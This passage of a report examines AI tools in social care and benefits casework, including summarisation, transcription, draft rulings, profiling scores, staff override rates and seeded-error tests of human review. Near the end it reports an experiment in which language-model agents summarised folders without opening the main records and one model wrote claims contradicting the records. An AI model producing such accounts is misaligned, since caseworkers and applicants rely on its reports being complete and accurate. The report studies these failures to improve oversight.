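Rickman's descriptions were an easy test because they were at most 500 words long, while a child protection file may contain dozens of notes from several years. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used 52,748 case notes on 720 families to test whether a model could track each family's progress towards the goals in its service plan, such as a father learning to control his anger.

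For 100 of the families, the team ran a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to keep the data on local computers. They prompted the model to summarise each note and then decide from the summary whether the note showed progress on a goal. One researcher read all 6,031 notes and labelled them by hand, consulting colleagues at the agency about ambiguous ones. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

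| Length of case | Agreement between model and researcher (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 0.604 |
| 233 to 387 days | 0.402 |
| 388 days or more | 0.470 |

In most cases, about half the notes were relevant to a goal. At that rate, a kappa of 0.6 means that the model and the researcher gave the same label about 80% of the time, and 0.4 means about 70%. Notes were about as long in every group, so note length alone doesn't explain the decline. Longer cases involved more court hearings, visits to children living away from home, and referrals to other services. New problems also arose that the service plan hadn't mentioned. For example, a plan might ask a parent to communicate better with a child, but the parent might then be under house arrest and unable to visit.

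The model tended to identify progress where the researcher saw none. That could make a stalled case appear to be progressing, and a supervisor might then review it less closely. Moon and colleagues concluded that the model could help staff spot gaps in simpler cases but failed at judgements that depended on social work training, where staff would most want help.

The study's labels mostly reflect one person's reading, and another social worker might have disagreed with some of them. The researchers also didn't run the model without the summarising step, so the results can't show how many mistakes came from the summaries and how many from the judgement that followed.

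### Transcription, and what staff gain from it

The first AI tool many caseworkers use is one that writes up their conversations. By early 2026, 85 UK local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to the charity CARE (2026), citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. The institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026).

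Interviewees said AI tools helped them spend less time on administration, build better relationships with clients and have a better work-life balance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). A social worker who isn't typing can look at the person she is talking to. A transcript may also preserve details and the client's own words that notes written from memory that evening would lose.

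Summaries can also give staff information that nobody would otherwise read. Rickman notes that care records can span decades and that people have suffered avoidable harm because workers didn't know about important details in them. If no one would open a 300-page file, a summary that includes three of its four warnings is better than no summary.

Similar gains appear when software fills in forms. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* describes a tool that about a dozen staff in Riverside County use during meetings with clients. It completes benefit applications from existing records, which leaves more time for conversation. It marks each field it has filled in and shows where the information came from. Before it starts, it lists what information is missing, making it one of the few designs that address gaps directly. The evidence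 comes from the developers and one user, so it shows what staff like about the tool but not whether clients' applications are more accurate.

The institute's interviews also revealed harm. CARE reports false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning could affect decisions about a parent's children for years, because later workers and summaries start from the record. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the 39 people interviewed could describe only the errors they noticed.

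Councils appear to know little more. They take a "limited and light-touch" approach to ethics and evaluation, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers assume full responsibility for the AI output but differ widely on how reliable it is and what human review should involve. They could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in AI notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. That gives them a reason to check the notes carefully, but also to keep quiet about an error they find later.

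### Drafts that come with reasons

A draft decision supplies an argument as well as facts. When the draft is a fluent refusal, the official has to work out why it might be wrong instead of why the claim should fail, and that takes time and confidence. In the Colorado unemployment trial, officials edited most of the tool's drafts, but they had no backlog.

Police forces already use AI to draft reports. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. It turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Because it uses only audio, the draft omits anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned, and the officer has to add it. Prosecutors may rely on the report to decide on charges before anyone watches the video.

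Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog. The software had picked up audio from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. That error was harmless because nobody could believe it, but an officer reviewing a draft might miss a line of film dialogue attributed to a suspect.

It's uncertain whether AI drafts save police time. In a randomised trial with 85 officers in New Hampshire, published in 2024, Ian Adams and colleagues found that AI drafts didn't make report writing faster. Since then, the main concern has been that the AI's first draft may not be kept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, reported in 2025 that the AI report-writing tool Draft One didn't save its original text, so a defence lawyer couldn't tell which words were the officer's. A California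 law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose AI use in reports and keep the first draft. Utah also requires disclosure.

In 2024, Nevada's unemployment agency agreed with Google to build a system that would read transcripts of appeal hearings and draft rulings for the officials who decide the appeals. Those officials would check each draft, but a factual mistake they missed would be hard to undo, because a Nevada court reviewing an unemployment case must accept the agency's findings of fact if there is evidence to support them. If the draft leaves out a witness who backed the worker's story and the official doesn't notice, the court may let the finding stand because some evidence supports it.

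Software can shape a case record without using AI. In 2018, Canada's immigration department introduced Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that displays details from many visa applications at once, one applicant per row, so officers can see the main facts without opening each file. It can also generate standard refusal wording, which the officer can edit. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and that officers make every decision. In a 2023 case, *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court accepted that an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

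Chinook could still have changed officers' work in two ways. An officer chooses what to look at in a file, but the program's designers chose its columns, so any fact without a column is left out for every applicant. Officers also have to justify refusing a visa in more detail than granting one, and the program's ready-made wording removes much of that extra work. Neither point proves that Chinook led to more refusals. To find out, the department would have had to compare decisions on similar applications with and without the program.

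Applicants first learned about Chinook largely through litigation, and the department said in court that it didn't keep the working notes officers made in the spreadsheets. Since July 2025, it has attached officers' notes to some refusal letters. If those notes contain only standard text, the applicant can at least see that they don't address her case.

### Comparing the summary with the full file

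An assessor can measure how a summary affects decisions by having staff decide the same past cases from different material. Two people who read the same full file will sometimes disagree, so each case needs three decisions. Suppose the invented office takes 500 old applications. For each one, two caseworkers decide from the full file, and a third receives the summary, with the file available and the usual time limit. The office assigns caseworkers at random so that strict and lenient ones are spread evenly.

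| Comparison | Cases with different decisions |
|---|---|
| Full file and full file | 50 (10%) |
| Full file and summary | 80 (16%) |

The summary adds about six points of disagreement, with a margin of error of up to 4.5 points. The assessor should then check which way the disagreements go. If the caseworker with the summary was the one who refused in 55 of the 80 disagreements, the summaries are probably losing facts that help applicants. Experienced reviewers can decide who was right by reading the full files for only the disputed cases, without knowing which decision came from the summary.

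If caseworkers with the summary make no more mistakes than those with only the file, and finish sooner, the tool is working. The assessor should also record how often they opened the file. If they rarely did, the good result depends on the summaries staying good, so the office needs to keep checking them. The assessor could also add a group who see only the summary, to show how much harm it could do when nobody has time to read the file.

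Counting errors in the summaries takes two checks. To find omissions, a reviewer reads the full file before seeing the summary, lists the facts that could change the decision, such as disability, household size or a recent job loss, and then checks whether the summary includes them. Someone who reads the summary first will tend to look for what it contains. To find inventions, the reviewer checks each statement in the summary against the file.

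| Error | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important facts missing from the summary | 80 | 1,600 facts in the files | 5% |
| Statements with no source in the file | 12 | 3,000 statements in the summaries | 0.4% |

If the 80 omissions fall in different summaries, 40% of applicants have lost a fact that could decide their case, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.6% of the tool's statements are accurate. The office should list which facts go missing, since an omission that usually affects disabled people needs a different remedy from one that occurs at random. It should count long files separately, because the Canadian study suggests that they are harder to summarize.

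Rickman's method can find changes of emphasis. The office swaps one detail that shouldn't matter, such as gender or nationality, in a few hundred records. It then generates several summaries of each version, to allow for random variation, and compares them. For drafts, the office can ask staff to record a provisional decision before they open the draft, then count how often they change it and in which direction.

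All of these checks need the original material. If an office deletes the recording once the notes are finished, or overwrites the first draft, neither the office nor an applicant's lawyer can run them. The easiest way to check for omissions is to ask the applicant, who already knows the facts. The office can send the cleaner her half-page of notes before anyone decides her claim and ask her what is missing.

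## What happens to staff discretion once a tool is in daily use

A caseworker who checks a tool's output carefully in its first month may work very differently after two years. By then the office may have raised its targets, redesigned its forms and changed how it treats staff who disagree with the tool. These changes can narrow or widen frontline discretion even if the software stays the same.

### Curtailment and enablement

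Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, reviewed the early research and named two positions. The *curtailment thesis* holds that technology reduces or removes frontline discretion, as it did in the Dutch student-grants service. The *enablement thesis* holds that technology gives staff and citizens extra resources for getting things done.

Some caseworkers expect to benefit from such tools. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a workshop where about 35 Danish caseworkers discussed a fictional unemployed woman with arthritis and early signs of depression. They voted on what an algorithm should do at four points in her case.

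| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a gentle internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether her health calls for a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The caseworkers wanted advice partly to help them persuade managers and clients. Medical evidence costs the job centre money and needs a manager's approval, so a recommendation from the software would strengthen the request. One caseworker imagined telling a client that most people in the same situation had benefited from a programme. But a manager who trusts the tool may turn down requests that it doesn't support.

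The participants were voting on imaginary tools, and only nine or ten of them had worked in a job centre. In later interviews, experienced staff said that a client may see a request for medical records as a breach of trust if it comes too early. So even the decision that nine people would have handed over to a tool depended on timing, which the workshop scenario made easy to miss.

In *Digital Discretion*, Busch and Henriksen (2018) reviewed 44 articles and concluded that technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services while weakening professional and relational ones. Roughly, the same tool may lead staff to treat applicants more equally but know each one less well.

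Asking staff whether they still feel free is a poor way to find out which effect is stronger. de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, surveyed 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. For 82 of them, software produced the verdict on each inspection, and they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. These inspectors felt slightly more constrained than the others, but the software explained only about 1% of the variation in how free inspectors felt. They also reported applying the rules more strictly, and feeling constrained didn't account for that. The software may have changed how they worked without their noticing much, but they may also have inspected different kinds of businesses from the others.

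Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* reports interviews with public servants who use algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it and few deferred to it. That is encouraging, but staff can report only the influence they notice. The same limit applies to the asylum caseworkers' assurance that the summaries hadn't influenced them.

The choices that staff lose pass to the people who write the tool, buy it and set its options, as Bovens and Zouridis argued about earlier software. Neither thesis covers this shift. A Polish system shows in detail how it works.

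### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to assess every unemployed person using 24 questions. The software answered eight from registration data, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. Each answer scored from 0 to 8 points. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstructed the scoring after a campaign group won a court case forcing the ministry to disclose it.

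| Score | Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–22 | I | 2% | Mainly job placement, with exceptions |
| 23–59 | II | 65% | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs |
| 60 or more | III | 33% | Almost nothing in practice |

The shares come from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. A group of civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire, and a statistician made small revisions. Their choices decided who got help. For example, they, rather than the counsellors, chose to give every woman one extra point. If a man scored 59, a woman with identical answers scored 60 and lost access to most programmes.

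Counsellors could change the profile, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. With an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor, that works out at one or two changes each. An agency could still claim that staff were in charge by quoting another figure from the paper, that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

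Despite the low rate, counsellors could affect the results by shaping the score before it appeared. The form listed 22 possible reasons for difficulty in finding work, but not homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem was having no address, and poor job-search skills for those with poor hygiene. Some counsellors made sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Counsellors had little time to do better, since the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to fill in.

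The required fields therefore moved staff discretion into data entry, where nobody could review it. Clients couldn't see which boxes the counsellor had ticked, and they had no right of appeal. The same thing can happen wherever staff enter the data that a tool scores. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, US child welfare workers often manipulated the CANS assessment to raise foster parents' pay, because good foster homes were scarce. Their motive was understandable, but anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the children had greater needs than they did.

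Managers also used discretion after clients had been scored. Job centres received bonus money for getting people into work, and the rules let them give profile I clients some profile II services in exceptional cases. One manager told staff to use the exception for motivated clients who were sure to succeed, and called this picking raisins. The system was meant to stop offices from favouring the easiest clients. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found the exclusion of profile III discriminatory, and the government withdrew the system in 2019.

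### The cost of disagreeing

Polish counsellors had to type a justification each time they changed a score, but not when they accepted it. The screen warned them that the system registered all changes, and the ministry could inspect them.

Even a little extra paperwork can make staff less likely to override a tool. In the invented food-aid office, caseworkers depart from the recommendation in 18 of every 100 cases when they can't see it, and in 12 when they can. If recording an override takes 20 minutes, a caseworker who handles 100 cases a month and overrides the tool in 18 would spend six hours a month on the paperwork. She could save two hours by accepting the recommendation in the six cases where she feels least sure. That would account for the whole drop from 18 to 12, even if seeing the recommendations never changed her mind.

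Written reasons are still valuable because they let an appeal official see why a caseworker departed from the tool. They would also have made it harder for Boston's housing staff to do favours. But staff have to give reasons only when they override the tool, so agreeing with it takes less work. An office can reduce the difference by asking for a short reason in a random tenth of the cases where staff agree, or by cutting the override form to one sentence and the page number of the evidence.

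Monitoring override rates can also discourage staff from overriding the tool. Suppose 100 caseworkers each have a true override rate of 12% and handle 100 cases a month, and managers speak to anyone who goes above 15% in a month. About 14 caseworkers will cross that line each month by chance. Within a year, managers will have spoken to more than four in five of them at least once, and most will have learned to override less.

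Some managers set explicit targets for how closely staff must follow a tool. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. The company denied using the prediction to decide coverage. A target like that leaves staff little room to depart from the prediction, even if they review every case.

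Fear of blame also pushes staff to follow the tool, as it does for child protection staff who could be blamed for closing a high-scoring referral. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a Roosevelt Institute report, cites the scholar Ben Green's argument that policies built on human oversight hold workers responsible for the technology's failures, instead of the companies that make it or the agencies that deploy it.

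### Rules that allow overrides in one direction

Spain has tried to limit police discretion to correcting the more dangerous mistake, which is underestimating the risk to a woman. Since 2007 its police have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software rates the risk of another attack. The rating determines how much protection the police must provide. Officers can raise the rating but can't lower it.

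Officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases. That rate doesn't measure the software's influence, but it does show that they seldom raised a rating, the only change the rules allowed. Raising a rating commits colleagues to more patrols and checks, so an officer in a busy station has a reason not to.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that VioGén had rated 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 killings as at negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove that the ratings were useless, because the software gave most women one of the two lowest ratings, and many victims would come from that group even if those women were much safer on average. To judge the override rule, the police would need to know how often officers thought a rating was too low but left it unchanged. An office can find this out by asking officers for their own estimate before the software shows its rating.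 The figures above describe the version before VioGén 2, which Spain introduced in January 2025.

Poland's rule let staff change the result in either direction, yet they did so far less often than staff in Spain. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an officer who fears a killing has much more reason to intervene than a counsellor with five minutes per client. But they suggest that a legal power to override shows little about staff discretion in practice without a count of how often staff use it, and in which direction.

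### A recommendation changed from the centre

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since 2013. When officers arrest someone they want to deport, the software assesses how dangerous the person is to the public and how likely they are to abscond. It originally recommended either detention or release, and officers could override it.

In 2017 ICE removed release from the recommendations its software could make. Officers could still release people, but each release now meant departing from the software's recommendation. Lawyers who sued ICE's New York office found that it released about 47% of the people the tool rated as low risk before June 2017, and about 3% from then until September 2019.

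The software change wasn't the only cause. The new administration had ordered wider use of detention in January 2017, and officers would have felt that pressure whatever the tool showed. Still, the case shows that outsiders might notice little when a tool changes. This one kept its name and its low-risk category, and officers could still override it. The public learned what had changed from journalists and lawsuits, and in 2020 a federal judge ordered the New York office to assess each person individually.

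Reconfiguring a tool can also make its override figures meaningless. An officer who kept releasing the same kinds of people after the change would have appeared to override the tool far more often. An assessor therefore needs a dated list of changes to the tool's thresholds, defaults and wording, with the name of whoever approved each one. If the supplier can change these settings without the office's consent, some of the staff's discretion has passed to the supplier.

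### Targets that use up the time saved

The enablement thesis depends heavily on staff having time to use their discretion. A tool that shortens routine work can free a caseworker to phone an employer or reread a file, but only if managers let her keep some of the time it saves.

Caseworkers in the hypothetical office handle five cases a day, which gives them 90 minutes for each. Suppose new tools cut the work to 60 minutes per case, not counting any time spent checking the tools' output.

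| Cases per day | Minutes available per case | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 30 |
| 6 | 75 | 15 |
| 7 | 64 | 4 |
| 8 | 56 | None (4 short) |

If the target is six cases a day, the public gets faster decisions and staff can still check the tool's output. If it is eight, caseworkers don't have time for the rest of the job, and checking is the easiest part to skip because nobody notices. An agency's claim that its tool saves a third of staff time is of little use unless the agency also gives the new target.

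The mix of cases staff handle can change as well. Shorey points out that when automation takes the repetitive work, staff spend their days on complicated cases, which makes the job more intense. Suppose half the invented office's cases take 45 minutes and half take 135, for an average of 90. If software handles the 45-minute cases and managers keep the target at five cases a day, caseworkers would need more than 11 hours a day to meet it.

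AI may not save staff any time. In a survey that Shorey cites, more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. The survey covered workers in general and counted any added task, even if the tool saved more time elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason to measure the time saved before raising a target.

### Loss of skill

Staff need to know the job well enough to notice when a tool is wrong, and daily use can erode that knowledge. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI. Some months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared two periods, so heavier workloads or different patients might explain part of the fall. The finding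 also may not apply to work such as reading benefits files, which takes a different skill from spotting small growths on video.

An office can lose skill through staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything. If a fifth of the invented office's caseworkers leave each year, only about half of the original hundred will remain after three years, and about a third after five. Everyone else will have learned the job with the tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that child welfare workers need about two years to become proficient, that many leave before then, and that inexperienced workers tend to assume the algorithms are objective.

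When Indiana modernised its Medicaid and food-aid applications, Shorey writes, it replaced local caseworkers' interviews with online forms and a call centre. The newly hired staff lacked the experience to evaluate complex calls, and denials rose by 50%. Indiana automated the process rather than giving staff a scoring tool, but the change removed the people who would have recognised a mistaken denial.

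Nevada plans to use software to draft rulings for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. One official called it "somewhat of a training tool as well" because it finds laws that staff may not know. That could help a new official, but someone who learns the law from the tool will find it hard to notice when the tool gets the law wrong. An office can protect against this by having new staff decide cases without the tool for their first few months, and by having all staff decide a few cases that way each month afterwards.

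### Software that checks the official's draft

The US Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims, uses software called Insight that works in the opposite order. Staff write a draft decision, and Insight then checks it for about 30 kinds of possible problem. For example, it can compare an age-related rule in the draft with the claimant's date of birth. It doesn't recommend an outcome or a remedy, and staff see an on-screen reminder that an alert is only a starting point for their own analysis.

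This design avoids several of the problems above. The official has already studied the file and formed a view, so the software can't supply a ready-made conclusion. Each alert also concerns a specific point that the official can check quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency's own studies linked Insight to better quality and faster work, but also that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy were limited. Glaze helped create Insight, and co-author Gerald Ray was a senior official in the appeals office, so they know the system well but aren't neutral judges of it.

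The average number of cases each appeals staff member completed rose from 94 in 2009 to 146 in 2013 and 161 in 2017, a 71% increase overall. Insight can't explain this rise, because it reached all appeals staff only in late 2017. By then the office had set numerical performance standards, reorganised its case flow and cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. A vendor could make Insight look responsible by comparing the 2009 and 2017 figures without saying when the tool reached all staff.

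The office also narrowed analysts' discretion before supporting it, replacing their free-form notes with an electronic form based on a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly all the errors the office found were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave the right result. Limiting that kind of discretion helps claimants, because nobody had chosen the shortcuts for their benefit.

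Insight worked more because of what the software did with its results than because an insider proposed it. Job centre staff and ministry officials also wrote most of Poland's questionnaire, but a Polish score closed off services unless a counsellor made the effort to reopen them. An Insight alert leaves the official's decision unchanged.

### Agents that prepare the whole case

AI agents can carry out a series of steps on their own, such as opening records, looking up rules and writing a recommendation. An agent that prepared the cleaner's case would choose which documents to open, which discrepancies to pursue and when to stop looking. Those choices are a large part of what Lipsky meant by discretion, and a caseworker who receives the finished file may not know about them.

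Direct evidence from benefit offices is lacking, but an experiment on simulated public-service records gives some idea of the risk. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models folders of documents, such as a hospital's staffing tables. When asked for a short summary of the files, the models produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only 50%. Some models may have taken the request to mean a list of the files. Most of the ten were small or old by late 2026, so current agents would probably read more.

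Another result may hold up better. When models were told to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, acted on a real problem in 87% of runs, far more often than the others. But in 35% of runs it wrote something that contradicted the records. The models that did little made few such mistakes because they wrote so little. A more active agent can do more useful work and still leave the caseworker with more to check.

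The office can easily use an agent's log to show the caseworker which documents the agent opened and, more importantly, which it didn't. If the cleaner's file has 12 documents and the agent opened nine, the caseworker can start by reading the other three.

### Signs of lost discretion in an office's records

A falling override rate is the most obvious sign that staff are using less discretion, but it can have other causes. If the hypothetical office's rate falls from 12% to 6% in a year, the office can investigate by again hiding the recommendation from staff in a random tenth of cases.

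| Share of decisions that depart from the recommendation | At the start | A year later, if staff defer more | A year later, if the tool has improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can't see it | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| Staff see it | 12% | 6% | 6% |

An ordinary management report shows only the bottom row, which is the same in both scenarios. In the first, the gap between the rows has doubled to 12 points, so the tool has more influence than before. In the second, the gap has shrunk to three points. The hidden rate might also fall because staff have learned to decide as the tool does, so experienced reviewers should check some of those decisions for accuracy. Separating new staff from veterans also helps. If newcomers override in 2% of cases and veterans in 10%, the average will keep falling as veterans leave.

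Busch (2019), in *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied Norwegian judges and tax officials and found responses to digital tools that ranged from habitual compliance to defiance. An assessor can look for habitual compliance in the written reasons for decisions by stripping names and dates from a few hundred refusals and counting how many share the same sentences. Some repetition is harmless, since many applicants fail the same income test. The assessor should take 50 files with the most common wording and check whether each contains the fact that wording relies on. If ten of them don't, caseworkers are signing reasons they haven't checked.

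Rising caseloads are the easiest sign to find. The assessor can plot monthly decisions per caseworker, mark when the tool arrived and when the target changed, and compare the plot with how long staff keep the original documents open. If output rises and reading time falls by more than the tool was supposed to save, staff are probably checking less.

Reading times come from logs of what staff do on screen. Staff who expect managers to use those logs against them may leave documents open without reading them. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers promise not to use such data in performance reviews. The assessor can make that promise easier to keep by reporting the figures by team, never by caseworker.

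## Testing whether staff catch the tool's mistakes

Logs can show that a caseworker opened a document, but not whether she noticed that the tool had misreported it. The office can find out by putting known mistakes into the tool's output and counting how many of them staff correct. The share they correct is the *catch rate*, and the belief that staff-only tools are safer depends on that rate being high. According to *From authoring to editing*, research on AI tools that write up doctors' consultations mostly measures time and workload, and doesn't show whether doctors catch the errors.

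### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some emphasise staff discretion to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research suggests people can't do so reliably. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. In other studies, automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

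Green's second objection is that such policies make bad tools acceptable. Officials approve a tool they don't fully trust because a person will check it, and when it fails, that person gets the blame. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

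There is also evidence that staff do catch mistakes. Green acknowledges that child protection staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. That is more than 500 corrections, but the catch rate can't be calculated from the overrides because they don't show how many errors the radiologists accepted. The corrections would be nearly all of the tool's mistakes if it made 600, but only about a quarter if it made 2,000.

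Human review also cut clinically significant errors in notes written by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in healthcare. However, omissions are harder to spot than garbled words, which often look wrong.

People can review some kinds of output well and others badly, and an office has to find out which kind its tool produces. Green proposes that agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they use a tool. The measured share of errors that staff catch would be part of that evidence. It would also make blame fairer, because managers who know that staff miss four errors in ten can't treat each miss as the caseworker's lapse.

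### What a reviewer needs

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that organisations assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to make it meaningful. A caseworker in a benefits office needs at least these four things.

A caseworker needs the source to check the tool's output. Radiologists can look at the same scan as the tool, but a caseworker may have to find one sentence in a 50-page transcript. People defer more to outputs that are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

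A caseworker needs time to catch the tool's mistakes. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a caseworker with three AI texts to check in each case would need 13.5 minutes per case. In the invented food-aid office, a target of six cases a day leaves 15 minutes per case for checking, which is enough, but a target of seven leaves only four. Checking can take longer when drafts contain mistakes or unnecessary details, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes for doctors editing AI-drafted replies.

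A reviewer needs the authority to disagree with the tool, in practice as well as on paper. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer. Long override forms and strict targets can take that ability away without changing anyone's formal powers.

Finally, she needs to learn about the errors she missed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 44% of the 141 who used AI note-taking said they found errors in 10–30% of the documents. These are only the errors they noticed, so a doctor with an accurate tool and a doctor who overlooks most mistakes could give the same answer, and neither would know whether they were missing errors.

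### How many errors get through

The number of serious errors that reach the public depends on the number of outputs *N*, the share *e* with a serious error, and the catch rate *c*.

errors that get through = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the invented office's tool produces 10,000 outputs a month and 5% contain a serious error. If staff catch and correct 60% of those 500 errors, 200 get through.

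| Outputs with a serious error | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 5% | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 150 | 100 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 50 | 200 |

Halving the tool's error rate does as much good as halving the share of errors that staff miss. But a lower error rate can also lead staff to miss a larger share, as the last row shows. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice, warns that a more accurate model can make people more likely to accept its remaining errors. An office that upgrades its tool therefore shouldn't assume that staff will still catch the same share of errors.

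Staff can also make correct outputs wrong. If they do this to 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 95 errors to the 200. Telling staff to be more suspicious might raise the catch rate, but any increase in wrong corrections would offset some of the benefit.

### A seeded-error test on closed files

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether people oversee AI effectively. An auditor can work through a checklist, asking for example whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a system could pass even if staff never catch its mistakes. Researchers can instead observe whether staff detect wrong outputs and override them, which takes more money and expertise.

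A *seeded-error test* is a fairly cheap version of the second approach. Airports do something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that baggage screeners examine. An office can plant the errors in closed files, so that no current claimant gets a wrong decision.

1. Experienced reviewers choose 1,000 closed files, remove names and agree on the correct decision for each.
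2. The tool produces its usual output for every file. The reviewers correct any mistakes they find, then put one serious error into each of 100 outputs, chosen at random. Errors copied from the tool's real failures are best, since invented ones may be too obvious. The original file must contain the evidence that would expose the error.
3. The office loads the files into a copy of its case system that can't send letters or change payments. If a caseworker wants to phone the applicant, a colleague gives the answer recorded in the file.
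4. A hundred caseworkers each decide ten files at the normal daily target. They know the test may include errors, but not how many or where. Nobody gets a file they handled before.
5. The reviewers count an error as caught if the caseworker corrected it, and separately record whether the decision was right. A caseworker can reach the right decision by luck.
6. Each caseworker sees the errors she missed. Managers see results for the whole office, not for individuals.

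If staff catch 60 of the 100 errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or just under 10 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At those rates, staff would miss between 150 and 250 of the month's 500 errors. A test with about 400 errors would narrow the margin to five points. A test with 25 errors of each of four types would measure the catch rate for each type only to within about 19 points, which is enough to distinguish a type that staff nearly always catch from one they nearly always miss.

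All 100 errors should be different. If the office put the same mistake into 100 files, it would learn only how well staff catch that mistake. The office should also set a pass mark in advance and compare it with the bottom of the range, because a result of 60% doesn't show that staff meet a 60% standard.

The test would take each caseworker about two days, or a tenth of the office's working time that month. Real applicants would wait longer unless managers spread the test over several months or paid for extra staff. An annual test would use less than 1% of staff time over the year.

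The test will probably overstate somewhat how many mistakes staff catch, because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Comparing how long staff spend on test files and on ordinary ones gives some idea of the size of this effect. Errors are also twice as common in the test as in the office's real work, which may keep staff alert. The test would need 2,000 files to match the real rate of 5%. It also covers only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of, so the office still has to look for new ones in the tool's real output.

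### Why one tool's mistakes repeat

Suppose 300 of the invented office's applicants each month have taxi fares that count as medical costs. If one caseworker in a hundred misunderstands the rule, about three applicants lose money. If the tool misstates the rule, the error appears in all 300 cases. If staff catch 60% of those errors, 120 applicants still lose money.

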